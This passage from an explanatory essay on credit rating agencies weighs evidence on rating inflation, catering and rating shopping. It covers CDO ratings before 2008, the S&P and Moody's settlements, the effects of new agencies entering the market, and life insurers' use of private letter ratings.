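| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 | 79% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 | 63% |
| Corporate loans | 16.0 | 30% |
| Bonds | 10.4 | 24% |

The CDOs that held mortgage securities got the smallest adjustments and suffered the most downgrades. CDOs of corporate loans got about twice as much extra AAA and performed far better. Something other than the adjustments must explain most of that difference, most likely that the model's assumptions about mortgages were badly wrong. But larger adjustments were still associated with worse downgrades after Griffin and Tang allowed for the type of CDO, so the adjustments and the bad assumptions probably both contributed.

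Griffin and Tang found a second discrepancy that is harder to attribute to bad forecasting, because the agency broke limits it had set itself. It had published the maximum chance of default it would accept for each grade. Until about April 2007, more than nine in ten of its AAA ratings met only the limit for AA. New deals then began to comply almost exactly, but the agency kept using the looser limit when it reviewed older ones. Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of a change. The agency was stricter than its published limits for the lowest grades, which seems inconsistent with trying to please clients. But those grades made up only about 5% of the value of the rated bonds, so the strictness cost issuers little.

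The looser limit added only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, but the limit and the adjustments together had a large effect. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average and would have been worth about $86 billion less.

### One top rating or two

Griffin, Tang and Jordan Nickerson then compared CDOs with one top rating to CDOs with two. If agencies keep to their standards and issuers shop, a deal with two AAA ratings has met both agencies' standards, while a deal with one may have failed to meet the second agency's, so deals with two should do better. If agencies cater, the second rating adds no information.

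The study covered 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Investors seem to have valued a second opinion, since they accepted yields about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on deals that both Moody's and S&P had rated. On an average AAA tranche of $547 million, even the smaller figure was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, three times the typical fee for a rating. But the deals with both ratings did worse. Their odds of an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken one of its conditions, were 2.5 to 4 times the odds for deals with only one of the two ratings.

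This finding counts against the idea that shopping alone inflated the ratings, but it counts less against honest error. If both agencies made the same mistake about mortgages, a second rating would be worthless, as it would be under catering. Neither explanation fully accounts for why deals with two ratings did worse, rather than about the same. Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have pushed weaker deals to get two ratings, or aimed those deals at less sophisticated investors. The comparison is also limited, because only 11% of the deals had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and the gap comes from deals issued in the last years of the boom. Deals that Moody's rated without S&P fared no better in later downgrades once the researchers allowed for the yields investors had demanded.

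The result also conflicts with Benmelech and Dlugosz's finding that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded. But they studied the securities inside CDOs, with data that ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010.

In a second, more direct test of the agencies' decisions, Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions that Moody's and S&P fed into their models for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults were correlated by 57%. When run through the same model, the two sets of assumptions gave AAA shares that differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63% of deals. Yet in the larger sample, when either agency rated a tranche AAA, the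 other nearly always did the same.

The agencies reached the same answer by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed 10 percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P went about 7 points above its own model, after controlling for other factors. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's went about 3.5 points above its own. The two agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one what the other was likely to say. S&P probably moved further because banks tended to design deals around Moody's model. The final AAA shares were closer to what Moody's model allowed than to what S&P's allowed.

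These findings fit poorly with S&P's claim that the other agencies' ratings were independent of its own. An honest agency might still move innocently towards a rival's view because it treats that view as useful evidence. Part of the pattern may also be mechanical, because if banks wanted AAA shares of around 75% whatever the deal, the agency with the lower model output would always have to adjust further. Controlling for the deal's riskiness in S&P's own model reduced the effect but did not remove it.

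Griffin and colleagues therefore looked at later downgrades and found that both agencies moved back towards their first opinions once the bonds had been sold and the pressure had gone. An agency that had learned something from its rival should have had no reason to reverse its adjustment. An S&P adjustment one standard deviation larger was associated with 93% higher odds of a more severe downgrade by S&P. For Moody's, the figure was between 32% and 42%. Where S&P had originally thought the assets riskier than Moody's did, it later tended to cut its rating by more than Moody's did.

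This is the best statistical evidence for catering, because honest error does not easily explain why an agency would abandon its own view and later return to it. It is not conclusive, though. Deals with low model output may have failed more often because they were worse deals, and controls can only partly account for that. Griffin and colleagues say they cannot entirely rule out other interpretations. Their findings also concern disagreements of a few points in deals where both agencies' models may have been far too optimistic.

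### Internal documents and settlements

Internal messages sometimes show what people at the agencies were thinking, which statistics cannot. In the best-known example, an April 2007 email that the SEC published in 2008, an analyst said that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The same analyst worried that the firm's model did not capture half of the deal's risk. But this was only one person's complaint, and Griffin and Tang note that the SEC examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. S&P's president told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the agency had compromised its standards to please issuers.

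In a 2007 memorandum, written before the worst of the financial crisis, Moody's chief executive Raymond McDaniel described the pressure on rating agencies to cater to clients. *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (Patterson, 2014) quotes him as writing that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers wanted high ratings, he explained, and investors did not want downgrades. In some sectors, he wrote, the market punished quality, because issuers hired whichever agency demanded the smallest cushion against losses for its highest rating. He warned that this kind of competition could put the entire financial system at risk. His position gives the account more weight, but he did not say that Moody's had given in to the pressure, and he had some interest in portraying his competitors as the lax ones.

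The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed many more such documents for its 2011 report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. It blamed the inaccurate ratings on the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and a lack of resources for rating bonds and monitoring them afterwards. The subcommittee treated both catering and error as causes, but did not estimate how much each had contributed.

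Catering and honest model error can be hard to separate even in principle. When the government settled its case against S&P in 2015, Stuart Delery, a senior Justice Department official, said the department had accused the agency of limiting, adjusting and delaying updates to its criteria and models to protect its market share and profits. If that is right, some of the model error was catering. An agency may build a bad model in good faith, then discover the problem and leave it alone because it would lose clients with a better model. To an outsider, the analysts would still appear to have followed their model faithfully.

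S&P paid $1.375 billion in a settlement with the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and accepted a statement of facts about its conduct from 2004 to 2007, according to the Justice Department. In Attorney General Eric Holder's summary of one admission, reported by the Washington Times (2015), S&P executives had complained that the company would not downgrade underperforming assets because it feared hurting its business. This conduct is hard to explain as honest error, although it involves keeping old ratings too high rather than granting inflated ratings in the first place. The amount S&P paid is weaker evidence than the facts it accepted, because S&P did not admit wrongdoing and a company may settle to end an expensive lawsuit.

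Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. The Justice Department said Moody's had acknowledged using a more lenient standard than the one it had published. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Settles Pre-Crisis Rating Charges for $864 Million* (2017) reports that this was an internal model Moody's applied to most tranches of certain mortgage securities. The discrepancy resembles the one Griffin and Tang found. As with the default limits, bad luck in forecasting cannot explain it, since the agency knew which standard it was using and investors did not. But a private standard may be looser because analysts believe it is more accurate, so the admission is stronger evidence that Moody's misled investors than of why it did so. Moody's (2017) stressed that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law.

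The penalties also give some idea of how much a certifier loses when it is exposed. S&P paid $1.5 billion in total, including a settlement with the country's biggest pension fund. Bloomberg's *S&P ends legal woes with $1.5 billion fine with U.S., states* (2015) put that at more than a year of S&P's profit. But the payments came about eight years after the ratings failed, and S&P remained one of the two largest agencies in the world. Real investors had few other agencies to turn to, and many of their rules still required a rating, whereas investors in the models stop listening to an agency that has lied to them.

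## What happened when new certifiers entered the market

Regulators have often responded to complaints about rating agencies by trying to admit more agencies to the market. In 2006 the US Congress passed a law that clarified how a new agency could gain official recognition, and by 2008 ten agencies were recognized. The established firms had argued against admitting more competitors. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) quotes 2002 testimony to the SEC in which Raymond McDaniel of Moody's said that newcomers had historically tried to attract issuers "by offering higher ratings".

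McDaniel had an obvious interest in keeping competitors out, but new certifiers do make shopping easier and leave the old ones with less future profit to lose if their reputations suffer. But a certifier that nobody can replace also risks little by doing poor work. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) points out that, in theory, quality can suffer when competition is either too strong or too weak.

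### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch was founded in 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew through a merger and two acquisitions. In the median industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in this growth across industries to test the effect of competition. Fitch's average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in air, water and truck transport it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition lowers standards, S&P and Moody's should have become more generous in real estate than in transport.

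Becker and Milbourn used about 1.1 million bond ratings and measured competition as Fitch's share of ratings in each of 24 industries each year. They then looked at the ratings from S&P and Moody's. Those two agencies rate essentially every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can add a Fitch rating but cannot easily hide the other two, so the study is mainly a test of catering.

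Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), S&P's ratings of firms were 0.19 notches higher on average. That is equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a notch. When they compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its accounts, the effect shrank to about one firm in nine. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17. Ratings increased more for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

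Second, ratings became a poorer guide to bond yields. The link between better ratings and lower yields was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile (31%) than where it was at the 25th percentile (13%).

The third result, on defaults, is the most striking. With a low Fitch share, firms that S&P rated speculative grade (below BBB-minus) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. With a high Fitch share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The regression's coefficients imply roughly these default rates:

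| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative-grade firms that default | Investment-grade firms that default | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 7.7 |
| 31% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2 |

Most of the change comes from fewer defaults among the weaker firms. That is odd if S&P was inflating ratings, because promoting the best speculative-grade firms to investment grade would make both groups riskier on average. This comparison doesn't control for year or industry. Fitch's share grew over time, so the second row may partly reflect later years in which fewer firms defaulted.

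When Becker and Milbourn added controls, ratings still predicted default less well where Fitch was strong. The effect was about half as large, and only weakly significant, when they let the link between ratings and default differ by year and industry. The sample contained just 186 defaults, 40 of them by investment-grade firms, so none of these estimates can be very precise.

### Whether industry differences explain the result

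Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the first result. After controlling for unobservable differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries, such as utilities always being safer than retailers. Differences that change over time are harder to control for. Suppose real estate firms became safer in ways their accounts did not show, and Fitch happened to expand in real estate in the same years. S&P's ratings would then rise along with Fitch's share even if S&P's standards had not changed. A researcher cannot solve this by controlling for everything about an industry in a given year. Fitch's share has only one value for each industry and year, so that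 control would remove it from the analysis too.

Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out such coincidences. They found no sign that Fitch grew faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning more. They also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 share alone, since it had the most room to grow where it had started small. The effects estimated this way were much larger, but they varied so widely that Becker and Milbourn trusted only their direction. Industries where Fitch started small may also have changed in other ways.

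The objection is serious for the finding about rating levels. The original effect was modest and only weakly significant in its strictest version, and the hundreds of thousands of ratings come from just 24 industries. The objection is weaker against the finding about indebted firms, because Becker and Milbourn compared firms in the same industry and year. An industry-wide change would not produce that pattern unless it affected indebted firms differently. The yield and default results also concern how informative the ratings were, which can get worse even if the average rating stays the same. The corporate bond evidence makes it plausible that Fitch's growth weakened the other agencies' ratings, but it is too fragile to establish that.

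Evidence from other countries supports Becker and Milbourn's findings. In *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019) studied S&P's ratings of companies in 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that they became stricter after S&P's market share rose. They also found that after the SEC recognised a Japanese agency, JCR, in 2007, S&P's ratings of Japanese firms became more generous compared with its ratings of firms elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific. The Japanese result is harder to interpret, though, because JCR already had about 70% of the Japanese market when it gained recognition, and its share fell to 60% afterwards, according to a summary by the university HKUST (2023).

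An agency can make its ratings stricter to protect its reputation without making them more accurate. Hung and colleagues found that S&P's ratings of comparable American firms fell by 2.6 notches over the period, while defaults in the United States declined. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share, which fits the idea that agencies protect their reputations more when those reputations earn them more.

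The effect of competition may also depend on who the competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of agencies' ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share and lower ones after the Canadian agency DBRS did.

### When a newcomer gains by being strict

The best evidence that entry can raise standards comes from ratings that tell customers how likely an insurer is to be able to pay claims. The A.M. Best Company had almost no competition in this market for decades. It came under criticism after a liability insurance crisis in the mid-1980s, and natural disasters then bankrupted numerous insurers in the early 1990s. S&P began rating insurers in the late 1980s. It gave full ratings to 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and to more than 250 by the end of the decade.

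Doherty and colleagues explain why a newcomer in this position might choose to be strict. Suppose the established agency gives an A to every insurer that scores between 70 and 90 out of 100, with scores spread evenly over that range. Customers who see an A expect a score of 80, so an insurer that scores 88 looks worse than it is. If a newcomer gives an A only to insurers above 80, customers who see its A expect a score of about 85. Buying this second rating therefore raises customers' estimate of the strong insurer by about 5 points. An A from a newcomer that gave one to anyone above 60 would not raise their estimate, because customers already know from the first agency's A that the insurer scored at least 70.

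The newcomer's natural clients are therefore the better firms within each of the old agency's grades, including the low grades, where firms also want to stand out from their group. But the strategy works only if customers know that the new A is harder to get and will pay more for a safer insurer. The model also assumes that the newcomer judges every firm correctly and honestly, and decides only where to set the boundaries between grades. It explains how a strict agency can find clients, but not how it would resist a client who threatened to leave.

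Doherty and colleagues tested this idea by using insurers' public accounts to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year. Their data covered 1989 to 2000 and included 217 failures. Through 1998, the average insurer rated by S&P was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average grades were very similar. When both agencies rated the same insurer, their grades matched 58% of the time, S&P's was lower 38% of the time, and S&P's was higher 4% of the time.

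These comparisons could mislead because insurers chose whether to ask S&P for a rating, so Doherty and colleagues also modelled that choice. As they expected, insurers were more likely to go to S&P if they looked safer than others with the same A.M. Best grade, or if they sold mainly to businesses. Businesses tend to care more than households about an insurer's strength, because state guarantee funds protect households better. After allowing for this selection, S&P's grades were still 0.43 of a grade lower than A.M. Best's on average, on a scale of a few broad grades.

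A.M. Best seems to have responded to S&P by giving customers more information. In 1992 it split its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+, and split B+ into B++ and B+. The average estimated chance of failure was 0.27% for insurers left in A+ and 0.18% for those in A++, close to the 0.16% for insurers S&P rated AAA. Doherty and colleagues say this is not conclusive evidence of a reaction to S&P, but the timing fits.

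The study has some weaknesses. Doherty and colleagues matched S&P's grades to A.M. Best's using the agencies' verbal descriptions, though they report that other ways of matching the grades gave similar results. The study also shows that S&P was stricter, which doesn't necessarily mean it was more accurate. The gap in quality between the two agencies' clients shrank as S&P grew and was no longer statistically significant by 2000, so S&P may have been strictest while it was establishing itself.

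S&P was also an unusual newcomer because it had rated bonds since the early twentieth century, and more than 70% of the insurers that bought its rating were already linked to it through corporate debt it had rated. An unknown agency would have found it much harder to convince customers that its A was a stricter grade than A.M. Best's.

Despite competition, A.M. Best has since been strict about at least one kind of risk. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more stringently than US regulators did in their capital standards.

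This evidence conflicts with Becker and Milbourn's less than it seems to, because Doherty and colleagues mostly measured the newcomer's standards, while Becker and Milbourn measured how the established agencies reacted. Fitch also entered differently from S&P. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's ratings averaged 0.2 notches higher than its competitors' ratings of the same bonds.

### Commercial mortgage bonds after the crisis

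*Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (Flynn and Ghent, 2018) examines the rating agencies that entered structured finance, the business of turning pools of loans into bonds, after 2008. These newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, especially to interest-only tranches, which receive leftover interest instead of repayments of the loans. They did so even though the established agencies' reputations were so poor that a strict newcomer might have expected to do well. Flynn and Ghent also found what they call suggestive evidence that the established agencies became more generous in the product types where newcomers gained market share.

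Much of this competition took place in commercial mortgage-backed securities, where the loans are on offices, shops and hotels. According to Baghai and Becker, issuers could still sound out several agencies privately before hiring any, and by the mid-2010s they had seven or eight to choose from. ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis-Era Lesson on Lofty Ratings Returns in Property Bonds* (2017) reports that smaller agencies, including DBRS and Kroll, took business from the big three around 2013 and 2014, and that investors warned at the time that the smaller agencies were too generous. Banks avoided Moody's after it demanded a larger cushion against losses on the riskiest bonds.

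Established agencies can also behave like newcomers if they lose their clients. S&P did so in fusion deals, the part of this market that combines a few large property loans with many small ones. In July 2011, after investors asked about its rating methods, S&P discovered that it had been calculating a key measure, how easily a property's income covers its loan payments, in two conflicting ways. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was almost complete, which delayed the deal for weeks. For more than a year after that, no issuer hired S&P to rate a fusion deal.

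In September 2012 S&P published new rating criteria, which some investors called lenient, and soon began to win deals again. Baghai and Becker compared its ratings with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same tranches, using 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014, of which S&P had rated 32. Before July 2011 S&P's ratings had matched theirs on every tranche. After its return, its ratings were on average about a tenth of a notch higher than theirs, and a fifth to a quarter of a notch higher excluding tranches that every agency had rated AAA.

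S&P's generosity looks commercially motivated, because it was limited to larger deals and those from larger issuers, with no similar change in other types of commercial mortgage deal. S&P recovered some but not all of its market share. Baghai and Becker note that the higher ratings may not have been the only reason, since S&P might also have cut its fees. Their published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), likewise says only that the easier standards "coincided with" a partial recovery.

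A tenth of a notch is a small effect, but the method may understate it. Baghai and Becker can only compare S&P with a competitor on tranches that both rated. If an issuer drops a strict agency and hires a lenient one, the two don't rate the same tranche, so their disagreement doesn't appear in the data. This probably happened in single-borrower deals, another type of commercial mortgage security. S&P rated 75% of them in 2014, and the magazine Financial Advisor reported that Moody's and Fitch required larger cushions. This weakens the finding that S&P didn't loosen its standards outside fusion deals.

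The comparison with the years before 2011 is also weak, because the agencies rated no fusion deals between mid-2008 and mid-2010. S&P may have begun loosening its standards before it was shut out. The newer of its two conflicting methods, from December 2010, tended to require smaller cushions, but S&P's reports to investors still gave figures from the older, stricter one. Baghai and Becker treat this as a procedural mistake, but regulators considered it misconduct in its own right.

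In January 2015 the SEC (2015) announced that S&P would pay more than $58 million to settle charges of "fraudulent misconduct", plus $19 million to settle parallel cases brought by New York and Massachusetts. S&P also had to stop rating fusion deals for a year. This was the SEC's first action against a major rating agency (Fortune, 2015). In a statement reproduced by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2016), Andrew Ceresney, the SEC's head of enforcement, said S&P had loosened its criteria "to obtain business" and then obscured the changes. The charges covered both the hidden change of method and misleading statements about the 2012 criteria. They are evidence of motive, which can't be obtained by comparing ratings, but they are a regulator's account in a settled case.

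Competition continued after the ban. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reports that investors were worried about an arms race between the agencies when S&P returned at the start of 2016. Critics now make a similar complaint about smaller agencies that rate the private loans held by insurers, according to *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025).

### Vehicle emissions tests

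Researchers have only a handful of rating agencies to study, but thousands of vehicle inspection garages. In many places, drivers must have their car's exhaust tested and can choose which private garage does it. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

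The second finding helps to explain the first. A driver who fails can easily go elsewhere if there is another garage nearby, so a garage loses more business by failing cars honestly. Bennett and colleagues argue that the pressure to be lenient is greatest when garages cannot compete freely on price, since leniency is then one of the few extras they can offer, and garages offered it even though it was illegal.

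Garage locations were not random, so areas with many garages may also have had newer or better-maintained cars, and higher pass rates alone would not prove misconduct. The loss of customers after a failed test is harder to explain by differences in the cars. This is also a fairly pure case of rating shopping because drivers gain nothing from an accurate test. The people who breathe the exhaust need accurate tests, but they never choose the garage or see the certificate.

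### When entry raises standards and when it lowers them

The clearest difference between these markets is whether the new certificate adds to the old one or replaces it. Nearly every insurer that hired S&P already had a rating from A.M. Best, so S&P had to offer something extra, and a harder test was one way to do that. A driver needs only one pass, and a bond issuer who can pick two agencies out of eight can leave out the strictest. In those markets, a newcomer can win business by replacing a stricter certifier. But insurance is the only clear case here of a newcomer being stricter, and it also had just one established agency, with broad grades, which may explain S&P's strictness instead. A randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat doesn't help separate these explanations, because it changed who chose and paid the auditors, not how many there were.

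An additional certificate can still reward leniency if official rules or contracts treat all certifiers alike. Until July 2005, a widely used Lehman Brothers bond index classified bonds by the lower of their S&P and Moody's ratings, so a bond rated BBB-minus by one and BB-plus by the other counted as junk. Lehman then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's. A BBB-minus from Fitch would now make the same bond investment grade, even if Fitch knew nothing that the others did not. Official recognition can have a similar effect. Doherty and colleagues cite a study by Kisgen and Strahan, which found that firms already rated by DBRS could borrow more cheaply after the SEC recognised it, apparently because regulated investors could now count its ratings and not because anyone had learned anything new.

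Being strict also helps a certifier only if the people relying on its certificates care who issued them. Businesses buying insurance had reason to care which agency had given an insurer an A, whereas a traffic authority accepts a pass from any licensed garage. Theories in which competition strengthens reputation, such as Johannes Hörner's, depend on buyers who follow each supplier's record and leave when it gets worse. The market for stock analysts is closer to what these theories describe. Becker and Milbourn cite Hong and Kacperczyk's finding that competition among analysts is beneficial, and note two differences from credit ratings: the investors who use the recommendations also pay for them, indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so mistakes show up quickly. A credit rating agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it is due, so it collects its fee long before anyone can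 fully judge the rating.

A certifier's own position also affects how strict it is. S&P was strict when it entered insurance in the 1990s, when it had a good reputation from its bond ratings and was selling an extra service to firms that wanted to stand out. It was lenient when it returned to fusion deals in 2012, after it had damaged its reputation and lost all its business there, and the issuers it needed to win back could hire someone else.

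## Ratings since 2008, when investors also gain from leniency

A strict certifier can win business if the people who rely on its certificates want accurate ones. Investors usually do, because they lose money when a highly rated bond defaults. But a high rating can also benefit an investor even when it is inaccurate. A fund barred from holding bonds rated below BBB-minus can buy a high-yielding bond if an agency rates it BBB-minus or higher, and a life insurer needs less capital for a bond with a better rating. Such investors may prefer an agency they know is lenient.

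The best-documented recent case is that of US life insurers, which now hold hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds with unpublished ratings.

### What a notch is worth to an insurer

An insurer must hold capital, meaning money of its own that absorbs losses before policyholders suffer any. US regulators set the minimum partly by applying a charge to each bond according to its rating. Kelkar, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Life RBC C-1 factors*, list the charges that took effect in 2021. Before adjustments for tax and for the number of borrowers in the portfolio, they include these:

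| Rating | Capital charge | Capital needed for a $100 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus | 1.02% | $1.02 million |
| BBB-plus | 1.26% | $1.26 million |
| BBB | 1.52% | $1.52 million |
| BBB-minus | 2.17% | $2.17 million |
| BB-plus | 3.15% | $3.15 million |

If an agency upgrades the bond from BBB-minus to BBB, the insurer needs $650,000 less capital. At a 10% annual cost of capital, that saves the insurer $65,000 a year, although the bond pays the same interest and is just as likely to default.

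Insurers gain more when a rating understates a bond's risk by more. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that insurers' publicly rated A-minus bonds yielded 1.67 percentage points more than government bonds, and their BBB-minus bonds 2.87 points more. At those yields, an insurer with a $100 million bond that is rated A-minus but pays like a BBB-minus would earn $1.2 million a year more than on an ordinary A-minus bond, and would need less than half the capital required for an ordinary BBB-minus bond. The insurer's owners get most of the benefit, while its policyholders have less capital protecting them against losses.

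Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris analysed this kind of demand in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In their model, ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat a bond. A modest regulatory advantage for high ratings can make ratings either more or less informative. If the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by selling high ratings for their regulatory value than by assessing bonds carefully, even if no investor is naive.

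In the earlier inequality, f > p × R, regulation raises the extra fee f, because an agency can charge for some of the capital it saves its client. Regulation also weakens the threat to R, the agency's future profit, because clients who want leniency will stay with an agency known to be lenient unless regulators stop accepting its ratings.

### Where official reliance on ratings survived

By the end of the twentieth century, regulators had written ratings into hundreds of rules on banking, pensions, insurance and other businesses, according to the Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*. A rating had become a kind of licence to sell a bond to regulated investors, and agencies charged issuers accordingly.

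The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tried to end this. It deleted references to ratings from several federal laws and ordered federal agencies to replace them in their own rules with some other standard of creditworthiness. It did not stop private investors from using ratings in their contracts and investment policies, and it did not bind US states, which regulate insurance. State regulators "can and do" still use ratings, according to *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a brief for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules.

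The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can assess a bond itself. But a bond with a rating from an approved agency normally skips that assessment, and the insurer uses the capital charge that matches the rating. An A from one approved agency counts the same as an A from any other. An agency only had to apply and have the SEC's official recognition to be approved. Sonnichsen and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that this left regulators "relying on them with no oversight".

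### Private letter ratings

An agency gives a private letter rating to the party paying for it and does not publish it. Insurers have to show the rating to the NAIC, and it reduces their capital charges exactly as a public rating would. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* names Egan-Jones, Kroll (KBRA) and Morningstar, which owns DBRS, as agencies that insurers often use for these ratings instead of the big three.

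Most private ratings are for private credit, which is debt that a borrower arranges directly with a few lenders instead of selling it on the open market. Private credit suits life insurers because they pay out over decades, so they can accept a bond that is hard to sell in return for a higher yield. A published rating could reveal a lot about the borrower's finances, which the borrower may not want competitors to see. Drexler and Polacek note that users of private ratings, including the investment firm Apollo, give confidentiality as their main reason.

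Life insurers' privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a May 2026 study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi for Columbia Business School. The share is much higher at some insurers owned by investment firms. The Financial Times puts it at 24% for Apollo's Athene and 36% for Blackstone's Everlake.

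Some of the larger published figures also count other kinds of debt. Moody's found that life insurers held $807 billion of highly illiquid debt at the end of 2025, a fifth of their fixed-income holdings. Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026) explains that this includes debt with no outside rating and debt without an observable market price. S&P Global (2026) reports that privately placed bonds reached a record 48.4% of all life insurers' bonds, but many of those have public ratings or an assessment from the NAIC's office.

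Drexler and Polacek tested whether insurers were after confidentiality or lower capital charges. Before 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, and every bond in a category carried the same charge. The 2021 reform introduced 20 categories. BB-plus and BB-minus bonds had both carried a charge of 4.46%, which fell to 3.15% for BB-plus bonds and rose to 6.02% for BB-minus bonds. Insurers that had bought heavily among the riskiest bonds in each old category therefore faced the largest increases, but they had no obvious extra need for confidentiality.

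Among large insurers, those facing larger increases in capital charges bought more privately rated bonds. The effect appeared in 2018, soon after insurers learned of the planned charges, peaked in 2021, and was gone by 2025, when the NAIC was scrutinizing private ratings more closely. Small insurers showed no clear effect. This is fairly good evidence that capital charges mattered, although insurers that already liked risky bonds in 2017 might have moved into private credit anyway. Drexler and Polacek also cite work by Harris and colleagues suggesting that specialist newcomers may have offered generous private ratings to gain market share just as insurers were looking to offset the new charges.

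The usual advice to have investors pay for ratings may not work for insurers. An insurer that mainly wants a lower capital charge has much the same interest in a high grade as an issuer. Earlier studies that Drexler and Polacek cite found agencies stricter when investors paid than when issuers did, but those investors were trying to choose good investments.

### The NAIC's comparison of 109 securities

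The most quoted figure in the debate comes from a comparison that analysts at the NAIC published in May 2024. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that the analysts looked at securities that the NAIC's own office had graded and that later moved to a private letter rating. Of the 109 such securities in 2023, about 97% received a better grade, and the average gain was 2.74 notches, up from 2.375 in 2020. The 2.74 notches measure the gap between private ratings and the office's own grades for the same securities, although the Financial Times has described it as a gap between private and public ratings.

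The 109 securities were not a random sample, so the figure is hard to interpret. An insurer has little reason to switch to a private rating unless it expects a better grade. Suppose the office and the private agency are equally strict, their errors behave like those in the earlier shopping example, and insurers switch only when the private grade is higher. The securities that switch then gain about 1.13s on average, where s is again the standard deviation of each rater's errors. If s is 2.4 notches, the average gain is about 2.7 notches, even though the agency is no more lenient than the office.

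An s of 2.4 notches is about four times what S&P and Moody's disagreements on mortgage securities would imply. Private loans may be harder to judge, but probably not by enough to make selection the whole explanation. Even if it were, the private grades would still be about 1.4 notches too high on average, because half of the gain in this example comes from agency errors in the insurer's favour. Rating shopping alone would then have reduced the insurers' capital below what the rules intended.

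The NAIC's office may also have been too strict. A private agency may have had better access to the borrower. As ThinkAdvisor describes it, the comparison did not check either grade against later defaults.

On May 15, 2025, the NAIC (2025) removed the report from its website for "further editorial work to clarify the analysis". It said it was considering how people might misconstrue or misuse the information it published, but did not say that any figure was wrong. The Financial Times attributes the withdrawal to a backlash from private capital groups and newer rating agencies, and was still calling for an updated version in June 2026. The withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the 2.74-notch figure was right.

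The Columbia researchers later studied the same kind of switch in insurers' annual filings. They found that bonds moving from the regulator's office to a private rating were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded, as quoted in Institutional Investor. This result is less one-sided than the NAIC's 97%, but it has the same selection problem.

### Telling inflation from better information

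A.M. Best found that more than 70% of insurers' bank loans with private ratings were investment grade (BBB-minus or better), while 54.7% of those without private ratings were below investment grade, according to Reinsurance News. Inflated ratings could explain this difference, but so could insurers seeking private ratings mainly for their better loans.

Later defaults can help distinguish the two explanations. If private agencies know more, bonds rated BBB privately should default about as often as those rated BBB publicly, and private grades should help to predict which bonds default. If private ratings are inflated, privately rated bonds should default more often than others of the same grade.

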